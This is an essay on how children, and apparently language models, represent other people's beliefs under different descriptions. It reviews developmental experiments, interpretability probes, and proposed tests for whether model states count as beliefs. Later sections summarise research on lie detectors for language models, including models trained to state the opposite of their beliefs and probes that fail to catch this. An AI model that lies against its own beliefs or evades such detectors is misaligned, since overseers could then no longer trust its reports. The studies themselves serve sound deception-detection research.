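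Apperly suspected that questions about what "we can say" were too abstract, so in another experiment a puppet called Heinz looked at an object in a box. One object was a rubber die that worked as an eraser, and another was a ball that was a present. The children knew both descriptions of each object, but Heinz knew only what he could see. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from five-year-olds, with different children answering each question.

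| Question (the right answer is "no") | Die that is an eraser | Ball that is a present |
|---|---|---|
| Does Heinz know that the die is an eraser (or the ball a present)? | 67% | 71% |
| Does Heinz know there's an eraser (or a present) in the box? | 14% | 18% |

On a standard false-belief task, 76% of the same age group succeeded. The difference between the two questions is large, but "yes" can be a correct answer to the second, because Heinz knows about the thing in the box and that thing is an eraser. Among 33 students aged 17 and 18, 30 said that Heinz did not know there was a present in the box, so older speakers usually interpret the question the other way. These results don't show whether the children misunderstood what Heinz knew or only how the question is usually interpreted.

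In *Children's mental representation of referential relations* (1998), Apperly and Robinson asked four- to six-year-olds where Heinz would look for an eraser. Heinz had seen an ordinary eraser in one box and a die in another, but didn't know that the die was also an eraser. He should therefore look in the box with the ordinary eraser. Many children got this wrong even though they had passed a false-belief task and correctly said that Heinz didn't know the die was an eraser. According to a later account of the experiment, they chose between the two boxes at random. Apperly and Robinson concluded that the difficulty was not purely linguistic, and that children can pass standard tasks with a more basic ability than researchers had assumed.

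### Were the tasks needlessly hard?

In *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed* (2015), Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues argued that the search task was difficult for reasons unrelated to aspectuality. The child has to remember two objects, and "an eraser" could mean either of them. Even adults often have trouble working out which of two things a speaker means.

One version of the test uses a single object, a soft toy that is a bunny on one side and a carrot when turned inside out. A puppet called Susi sees the bunny go into the first of two boxes and leaves. The experimenter then turns the toy into a carrot. Susi returns and watches the carrot move to the second box. The test question is where Susi will look for her bunny. The correct answer is the first box, because she doesn't know that the carrot is the bunny.

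Of the 20 four- and five-year-olds in this condition, 14 answered correctly on the first trial, and 15 passed a standard false-belief task. Other children tended to choose the second box if the question was about the carrot or if Susi had seen the toy change, so a general preference for the first box doesn't explain the correct answers. These spoken answers require more than registration. Susi has watched the toy itself move, so a system that recorded only where she last encountered it would expect her to look in the second box.

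Since children might have thought of the toy as a bunny with a carrot hidden inside, Rakoczy and colleagues also used a pen that rattled and a figure called Peter who could dress as a firefighter. The 26 children, aged three to five, did about as well on these tasks as on standard false-belief tasks, and scores on the two correlated at about .8 after controlling for age and verbal ability. This suggests that children begin to understand false beliefs and aspectuality together. In *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind*, Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy (2018) found the same in 84 children aged three to six. But when they gave 81 two-year-olds interactive versions that didn't rely on such explicit questions, the children managed only those that didn't involve aspectuality. This fits the view that younger children track something simpler than belief.

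In *The Development of Understanding Opacity in Preschoolers*, Gut, Haman and colleagues (2020) objected that the groups in the first bunny experiment were small and mixed four- and five-year-olds. The experimenter had also told the children that changing the toy was a trick on Susi, so a child who knows that tricks make people do the wrong thing could choose the empty box without considering what Susi thinks.

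One study tested 120 Polish children with a chocolate box that contained pencils and with a toy car that was also a pen. An adult saw the chocolate box, or the car in its box, and left the room before the child learned about the pencils or that the car was also a pen.

| Age | Correct: "Does she know there are pencils in the box?" | Correct: "Does she know there is a pen in the box?" |
|---|---|---|
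| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 90% | 63% |
| 6 | 90% | 87% |

Gut and colleagues concluded that understanding aspectuality comes about a year later and requires a richer concept of belief. But their question about the pen can be read in the same two ways as Apperly's question about the eraser, because the woman has seen the thing in the box and it is a pen. The question about the pencils can be read only one way, because she hasn't seen them.

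Their second experiment avoids this problem because children had to predict which stickers the woman would put on the box. Among five-year-olds, 80% chose correctly for the chocolate box but only 40% for the car. This is better evidence of a delay, but some children may have been labelling the contents instead of predicting her choice. A picture of a pen is a correct label for the car, whereas the woman would have no reason to choose a picture of pencils.

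*Intensionality is more cognitively demanding than false belief in adults* reports a sentence-reading experiment in which adults, too, found aspectuality harder than false belief. Slower or less reliable performance is therefore not enough to show that someone lacks the concept.

### Mental files

A further experiment suggests that children can give the right answer in a one-object task without thinking about what Susi doesn't know. Perner, Huemer and Leahy (2015), in *Mental files and belief*, explain this with the idea of a mental file, which stores what someone knows about an object under a particular label. For a ball that is also a rattle, an adult would do the following:

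1. Open a file labelled "ball" for the object, and another labelled "rattle" when they learn that it is one.
2. Link the two files, so that information passes freely between them. If someone says that the rattle is in the second box, the adult concludes that the ball is there.
3. Open a separate "ball" file for Susi, recording what she knows about the ball. Perner and colleagues call this a vicarious file. It has only a restricted link to the adult's own file, which prevents Susi's mistakes from being treated as facts.
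4. Open a "rattle" file for Susi only if she has come across the object as a rattle, and link it to her "ball" file only if she knows that they are the same thing.

Perner and colleagues think children begin linking files at about four, when they pass false-belief tasks. But until about six they give other people too many files and don't link one person's files to each other.

This would explain the mistakes about Heinz. A child who sees him look at the die gives him a "die" file and also, wrongly, an "eraser" file. She knows he can't see that the die is an eraser, so she leaves that fact out of his "die" file and correctly says he doesn't know it. But when he wants an eraser, she finds two "eraser" files, one for each box, and picks one at random.

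It would also explain why the one-object task is easy. Susi sees the ball go into the first box. Later the experimenter hides the ball in his hands, calls it a rattle and moves it to the second box. The child updates Susi's "rattle" file but not her "ball" file, because the two aren't linked. The child correctly says that Susi will look for the ball in the first box, but would give the same answer even if Susi knew that the ball was the rattle.

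Perner and colleagues tested this prediction with 51 children by letting Susi find out that the ball was a rattle before the move, so she should now look in the second box. The important group was the 24 children who passed a false-belief task but couldn't yet say that a mistaken person would claim to *know* where the object was. Only 20% of them answered correctly when Susi knew that the ball was a rattle, compared with at least 80% when she didn't. In a repetition with 21 such children, the figures were 24% and 81%.

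Children who failed the false-belief task did better with the informed Susi, because they named the place where the ball really was. Performance therefore fell as children came to understand false belief, then rose again when they could answer the harder question about knowing. This prediction is unusual, which makes the result impressive. Children might have taken "a rattle" to mean a new object, but they would have taken "a thing that rattles" the same way, and they did well with that wording.

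In *Mental files theory of mind*, Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017) returned to the die and the eraser with 129 children, and now proposed that a child opens files for Heinz when Heinz encounters the object. She has no reason to give him an "eraser" file if he sees the die before she learns that it is also an eraser, or if he only hears someone mention "a die". Among the 70 children who passed the false-belief test but not the harder question, 47% chose the right box when Heinz saw the die after they had learned that it was also an eraser, compared with at least 73% in each of the other three conditions. All four conditions had two erasers and the same ambiguous request for "an eraser", so ambiguity alone can't explain the original difficulty.

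The theory doesn't seem to explain the bunny result, though. Perner and colleagues assume that when a person sees something happen to an object, children add the event to all of that person's files for the object. Susi watched the carrot move, so her "bunny" file should have been updated and the children should have chosen the second box, but most chose the first.

Together, the studies suggest that some four- and five-year-olds can take a person's description into account in simple cases, but many can't reliably until about six. They also show why it isn't enough to test only a believer who doesn't know that two names refer to the same thing. A system may get this case right only because it never treats anyone else as knowing that they do.

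### What probes found in older language models

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, looked for opacity inside two language models, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and BERT-large (340 million). They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in how they referred to something, and kept only names and descriptions that the model could already connect. They treated "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" as having the same meaning. They treated "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" as having different meanings, because she may not know that they are the same person.

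A probe trained to tell from the models' activations whether two sentences were equivalent scored 100% for both models. But all the pairs with a verb such as "wants", and no others, were non-equivalent, so the probe could succeed by detecting the verb.

To prevent this, Wu and colleagues joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", so that every sentence contained both kinds of verb. The probe then had to distinguish changes in the clause about speaking, where they make no difference, from changes in the clause about wanting, where they do.

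| Pairs of sentences | GPT-2-XL | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Joined sentences, all pairs | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Joined sentences, equivalent pairs | 85.3% | 72.4% |
| Joined sentences, non-equivalent pairs | 15.5% | 29.6% |

The overall scores are no better than guessing, and the last two rows show that the probe mostly output "equivalent". The researchers trained it on joined sentences of the same kind, so unfamiliar test sentences don't explain its failure. A comparison that needed no training was consistent with this result, since the activations for equivalent simple sentences were not reliably more alike than those for non-equivalent ones.

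The failure is limited evidence. The probe was simple and received only one summary of each sentence, so it could have missed information elsewhere in the model. GPT-2 also read each sentence without being asked anything about it. If a model works out the consequences of a belief only when a question requires them, as the lookback experiments suggest, there may have been little for the probe to find.

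Even a model that succeeded could have learned only which verbs block the swapping of names, and still have been unable to predict what anyone would do. Wu and colleagues decided which pairs were equivalent from the verb alone, and no story described what the woman knew about Gagarin. They thought that people without training would probably also call many of the non-equivalent pairs equivalent, perhaps because they read them as being about the thing itself.

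These models are far weaker than those of 2026. A current model will very likely say that Lois Lane can believe Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, but philosophers discuss this example so often that the model could have learned the answer from their writing.

No recent model has yet been tested with an unfamiliar object, two names for it, and a believer whose knowledge of the names varies. The experiments that found the value slot and the router didn't include such a test. Steele and colleagues write that belief differs most sharply from other contexts in that it blocks the substitution of one name for another. But their texts generally use one name for each object. The exception is a set about an actor and a character, which contrasts real life with a show rather than what different people know. Their finding that models handle belief much like paintings and the past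 therefore comes from texts that leave out the feature most likely to distinguish belief from the other two.

### A test with two names

A suitable story could go like this. The Harrow cup and the Linton cup, both blue, are in a cupboard. Anna sees them there and goes out. Ben takes out the Harrow cup, paints it red and enters it in an auction as Lot 7. When Anna comes back, she doesn't recognise the cup, and she has never heard the name "Lot 7". Out of Anna's hearing, Ben tells Carol which cup Lot 7 is. Anna then watches him carry Lot 7 to the van. The test question is "Where will Anna look for the Harrow cup?"

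She will look in the cupboard. In a matched version, Ben tells Anna out of Carol's hearing, and she will look in the van. The two versions mention the same names and places in the same order, so a model can't answer both correctly by repeating a word or choosing the last place mentioned.

Three kinds of system would behave differently:

- A system with only **situation labels** files each statement under the person it concerns, using whatever name the text gives. Under "Anna" it has the Harrow cup in the cupboard and Lot 7 in the van. It says "cupboard" in both versions, much like the children who went wrong about the informed Susi.
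- A system that tracks **registration** connects Anna with the cup itself, which she last saw going into the van. It says "van" in both versions.
- A system that grasps **aspectuality** also records whether Anna connects the red cup with the Harrow cup. It says "cupboard" in one version and "van" in the other.

Answers alone could separate these patterns, but interventions would help show how a language model produces them. Researchers could first look for the model's own link between "Lot 7" and "the Harrow cup". They would run a second story in which Ben paints the Linton cup, then copy a small part of the model's activations from the words that introduce Lot 7 into its run on the first story. The text hasn't mentioned the van at that point, so the copied part can't contain the answer. If it encodes the link, the model should say that the Harrow cup is still in the cupboard.

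The next intervention would target what Anna knows. The researchers would copy activations from the sentence in which Ben tells Anna which cup Lot 7 is into the story in which he tells Carol instead. As a control, they would copy activations from a story in which Ben tells Anna when the auction starts. If only the information about the cup changes where Anna is expected to look, the effect isn't just due to a general signal that someone has told her something.

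The table gives the percentage of "van" answers that each kind of system might produce. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Question | Situation labels | Registration | Aspectuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Harrow cup? (Correct: van) | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Where will Anna look for it if Ben told only Carol? (Correct: cupboard) | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Where will Anna look for it if Ben told her? (Correct: van) | 5 | 95 | 95 |
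| Ben told only Carol, and the researchers break the system's own link between the names. Where will Anna look? | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Ben told only Carol, and the researchers copy in Anna's knowledge of the link. Where will she look? | 5 | 95 | 90 |

Breaking each system's own link should make all three systems say that the Harrow cup is in the cupboard, which would confirm that the intervention worked. Only the system that tracks registration should also change its answer about Anna, because it never separated her view of which cup is which from its own. Copying in Anna's knowledge should change the answer about her only in a system that represents how she thinks of the cup, and it should not change the answer about the real cup.

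Researchers could start with the lookback mechanism. In those experiments, the model gave each object a number and used it to find what a character believed. If a model gives the Harrow cup and Lot 7 the same number, its behavior may match the registration column. If it gives them different numbers and keeps no record of whether Anna connects them, its behavior may match the situation-label column.

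A system could still pass by keeping a list of which names each person has been told, so the story should also vary how Anna learns that Lot 7 is the Harrow cup. She might scratch the red paint and recognise the blue glaze underneath. The questions should also cover more than places, such as whether Anna, who would never agree to sell the Harrow cup, will object when Ben sells Lot 7. If she has always known that the Harrow cup was her grandmother's, the system should expect her to look for her grandmother's cup wherever she would look for the Harrow cup. A system that treats her belief as a word-for-word quotation will miss this.

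## Testing whether the attributing state is itself a belief

A language model that had learned only how stories like Anna's usually continue could answer every question about her correctly without believing anything about her. A phone keyboard can suggest "tomorrow" after "see you" without having any belief about a meeting. The model believes that Anna believes the cup is blue only if it takes this to be true of her and relies on it when working out what to say or do. It should also drop this belief when it learns that she has seen the red paint.

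*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a state inside a language model should meet before we treat it as a belief. Some critics say that a model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and humans still came to track the truth about many things. A model might also track the truth because this improves its predictions, and the four conditions are meant to test whether it does.

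### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely. For the outer belief, the model should tag "Anna believes the cup is blue" as true while tagging "the cup is blue" as false. The value slot, which holds the colour in an answer, is not a candidate on its own because it holds part of what Anna believes, not whether she believes it. Steele and colleagues say they take no position on whether their findings meet the four conditions.

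| Condition | What it requires | A state that would pass | A state that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. | It marks "Anna believes the cup is blue" as true if she left before the painting, and as false if she watched. | It marks the sentence as false in both stories because the cup is red. |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together, survive rewording and extend to combined sentences. | It gives the same verdict on "Anna takes the cup to be blue". | It marks both the sentence and its denial as true. |
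| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects. | A probe trained on stories about cups also works on what Ben thinks about train times. | The probe works only for colours. |
| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output. | When researchers switch it to "false", the model no longer advises Ben to tell Anna about the paint. | The switch changes nothing except the word after "Anna thinks the cup is". |

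A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

Coherence needs care here because a sentence about Anna's belief has two places for a "not". Let *p* be the model's degree of belief in a sentence. It should satisfy

*p*(Anna believes the cup is blue) + *p*(it is not the case that Anna believes this) = 1

The model's degrees of belief in "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "Anna believes the cup is not blue" needn't add up to 1. If Anna has never heard of the cup, both should be close to 0. A good test therefore includes someone with no opinion. A system that always attributes one of these beliefs to Anna is incoherent about her, even if its beliefs about cups are coherent.

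Uniformity is also a demanding requirement. The belief about Anna is one of the model's many beliefs, so a probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true should ideally work on the sentence about her too. Models may not meet this standard even for ordinary facts. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that true and false sentences about cities differ along one direction in a model's activations when the sentences are positive, and along another when they contain "not". They treat uniformity as a practical requirement and allow that better methods might show that models meet it.

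Their example of use is a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers pushed its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that the model had been relying on the state.

### When a probe tracks something else

A probe can be highly accurate without detecting a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that other researchers had trained to tell true sentences from false ones, using a collection without negations. On common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original collection.

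Adding negations is easy, but separating truth from other properties is harder. On any list of settled facts, the true sentences also tend to be the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. Requiring coherence doesn't solve this, because the claims that are true in a fictional world can also be coherent.

"Anna believes the cup is blue" is usually true when the word "blue" appears near her name, when the cup was blue the last time she saw it, and when she is likely to say "blue" next. To separate these cues from her belief, a test could include a story in which she last saw the cup when it was blue but has since heard that it was painted red, and another in which she knows it is red but plans to say "blue" to tease Ben.

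*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception respond to such substitutes. It uses texts in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one set, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. "(13)" was correct but broke the instruction, while "[11]" was wrong but followed it. In other sets, the false answer was the more likely continuation, or it agreed with the beliefs of a character the model was playing. All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new probe, trained on simple facts that included answers in conflict with an instruction, passed all three.

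In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained thirteen models to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked their written reasoning for the hidden beliefs. Detectors that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe result indicating that a model believes something about Anna therefore needs support from other evidence.

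### What each theory of belief would conclude

How much evidence it takes to show that the attributing state is a belief depends on what a belief is. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare the main philosophical theories. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal state with that content and the right causal powers. Dispositionalists hold that it means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if the thing were true. Interpretationists, such as Dennett, hold that a system has the beliefs that make the best sense of its behaviour.

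Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models mainly for practical reasons. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't receive winnings and may have no preference for them. Researchers can also inspect and change a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show that behaviour can still provide good evidence. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which one player secretly has the role of the werewolf), and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case, they asked for sixteen different outputs, including probabilities, practical decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number *z*, standing for the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. If *P* is the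 chance that the model says yes to a particular question, their formula is

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = α + β · log[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. Some questions may therefore get a "yes" more easily than others, but the details of a patient or a game can affect the answer only through *z*.

Smolin and Wilder used a model's probability judgements to predict its decisions, and vice versa. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

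None of these cases was about anyone's beliefs, but the same design would work for beliefs too. A story could leave it unclear whether Anna looked back as Ben opened the paint. The model would then estimate how likely she is to think the cup is blue, decide whether to warn her, and accept or refuse a bet that she thinks so. These answers should be consistent with each other. For example, the model should accept a bet that pays two to one if it estimates the chance at above one in three.

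Suppose a model did well on this test, but nobody could find a state inside it that met the uniformity condition. An interpretationist would conclude that it has beliefs about Anna's beliefs. Most dispositionalists would agree if the pattern also held in situations outside the test. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, would regard a model without experiences as a borderline case. A representationalist would want to know which state carries the content before deciding.

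Suppose researchers found a clear internal state that affected only the next word after "Anna thinks the cup is". That state would not count as a belief under any of the theories. An interpretationist or dispositionalist would find too little behaviour to support attributing a belief, and a representationalist would say that the state lacks the causal powers of one. Evidence about how the system uses the state therefore matters whichever theory a judge prefers.

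### Reporting a colour and reasoning with it

If a model believes something about Anna, that belief should affect both what it says about her and what it infers. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues tested whether the same internal state affects both reports and inferences about an object's actual colour. They gave models a rule that assigned blue and green things to one person and red and brown things to another. They then trained one subspace to control which colour a model named, and a separate one to control who it said would get the object.

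| Model | Subspace trained to control | Change in the named colour | Change in who gets the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | the named colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | the result of the rule | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | the named colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | the result of the rule | 0.29 | 1.00 |

A score of 1.00 means the answer changed every time. In Qwen, the researchers could change the colour the model named without ever changing how it sorted the object. Naming and sorting were less cleanly separated in Falcon3, and a third model, Pythia, couldn't apply the rule.

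This doesn't show that Qwen had two conflicting beliefs about the colour. Both subspaces depend on the same colour in the text, and the researchers made their swaps in Qwen at layer 34 of 36, when the model may already have been computing separate answers. A single earlier state could have supplied both answers. In Falcon3, they intervened at layer 13 of 22 and found more overlap between the subspaces. That fits this explanation, but the models also differ in other ways.

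The result limits what we can conclude from the value slot and the router, because the experiments that found them measured only the colour the model named. A further test could use a story in which Anna washes blue cups by hand and puts red ones in the dishwasher. Researchers would change the model's answer about what Anna thinks from "blue" to "red", then ask what she will do with the cup. If the model still predicts that she will wash it by hand, they have changed only its report, not the information it reasons with.

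*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that internal states guide answers. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions with two competing answers. For example, a prompt might attribute to an encyclopedia the claim that the capital of France is New York. While the model reasoned, they measured how easily they could decode "Paris" or "New York" from its activations. They then strengthened the answer the model had not chosen. Across two kinds of question, this shifted the balance between the answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

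A shift in the balance doesn't necessarily change the final answer, so these figures overstate how often the models would have answered differently. The researchers may also have strengthened a concept rather than a belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". Similarly, "Paris" could be active while a model is rejecting it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over all of the reasoning, but their method still detects concepts more directly than beliefs.

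The same paper also tests whether models can monitor their *own* beliefs. The researchers gave the models thirty questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly one answer had dominated their activations, then had them label new questions. On factual questions, Llama was right 46% to 54% of the time, against 33% by chance. When the researchers inserted a state that encoded the false answer, Gemma gave that answer's dominance the highest label in 47% of cases, up from 17%. The models evidently had some access to these states. But the researchers didn't tell them that the labels concerned belief, so they could have sorted the states without representing them as beliefs.

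All these experiments concern a model's own answer to a question about the world. Nobody has yet shown that the same internal state guides both what a model reports about Anna's belief and what it infers from that belief.

### Whose belief about Anna?

Language models readily play characters, which makes it harder to tell who holds the outer belief. Suppose a user asks a model to play a detective who is sure that Anna watched Ben paint the cup, although in the story she didn't. In character, the model says that Anna knows the cup is red. This could be the model's own view or only part of its portrayal of the detective. In the second case, the model has attributed to the detective a mistaken belief about Anna.

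Von Klinski and colleagues use a model's "default belief" as their reference point, meaning the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as the assistant and others in the role of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many existing probes failed to mark the characters' claims as false by the assistant's standards, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the same character's instructions. So a probe may not be enough to determine what a model "really" thinks.

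The assistant also may not keep its own view in every role. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemini a far-fetched part as a secret agent, and it responded with stage directions like those in a novel. When told it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. But when its instructions said it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to make it drop the claim. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues suggest that the plain statement had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

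A judge can use the same check for beliefs about Anna. If the model says, as soon as the user ends the game, that Anna thinks the cup is blue, the detective's view was probably just part of the role. If it still says that she knows about the paint, the role may have changed the model's own view. Smolin and Wilder suggest measuring who holds a belief. They let a model reason for a while, had several copies continue from the same point, and compared the copies' beliefs. Beliefs changed enough during the reasoning that it sometimes makes sense to attribute them to one running copy rather than to the model in general.

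Actions outside the game would be better evidence than more conversation. Smith and colleagues observe that saying and doing are not clearly different for a chatbot, so there is little to check its words against. An AI agent that can send messages has more ways to reveal a belief. If Anna is a real colleague, and the agent plays the detective in one window but sends her a note about the paint in another, we have good reason to think it believes that she doesn't know.

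### Does anything last between questions?

People keep their beliefs when nobody is asking about them, but the models that Steele and colleagues studied seem to look up a colour again each time they need it. When a text gave colours for two objects, a probe applied at a later mention of one object recovered that object's colours only slightly better than the other's. The difference disappeared after about sixteen sentences of filler. This suggests that the model doesn't keep a settled view about the object from one sentence to the next, and the same may be true of its view about Anna.

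Chalmers offers a partial reply by distinguishing occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, which can become active. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he suggests, occurrent attitudes are in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. That works for facts about Paris, but a model that has just read about Anna has not stored that information in its weights. The text, the activations already computed for its words, and the model's ability to use them are what last. Whether they amount to a dispositional belief depends on how reliably the model finds the right information and takes account of later events.

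Some evidence suggests that models do take account of later events. In a small test with GPT-4o mini, Steele and colleagues stated what a character believed about an object's colour and then had someone repaint it. When the character could see the repainting, the model switched to the new colour 91% of the time. When the character couldn't see it, the model kept the old colour 84% of the time. The model was therefore doing more than repeating the stated belief or the last colour in the text, though it still made a fair number of mistakes.

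Herrmann and Levinstein do not include stability over time among their conditions. They think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, but not while training is still changing the weights. A judge who wants a longer-lasting belief can look at language agents, which combine a model with a written memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents in a simulated town that record what they observe and consult those records when they plan. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

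Such an agent could store the sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" for weeks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that sentences in an agent's memory can be beliefs even by representationalist standards, since they are true or false and affect what the agent does. But a test should also check how the agent uses the sentence. It could let the agent record Anna's belief, give it several days of unrelated work, and then have Anna ask it to fetch "the blue cup". The agent should bring the repainted cup, which is now red, and explain what happened. If Anna has seen the new paint in the meantime, the agent should have updated its record and should ask which cup she means.
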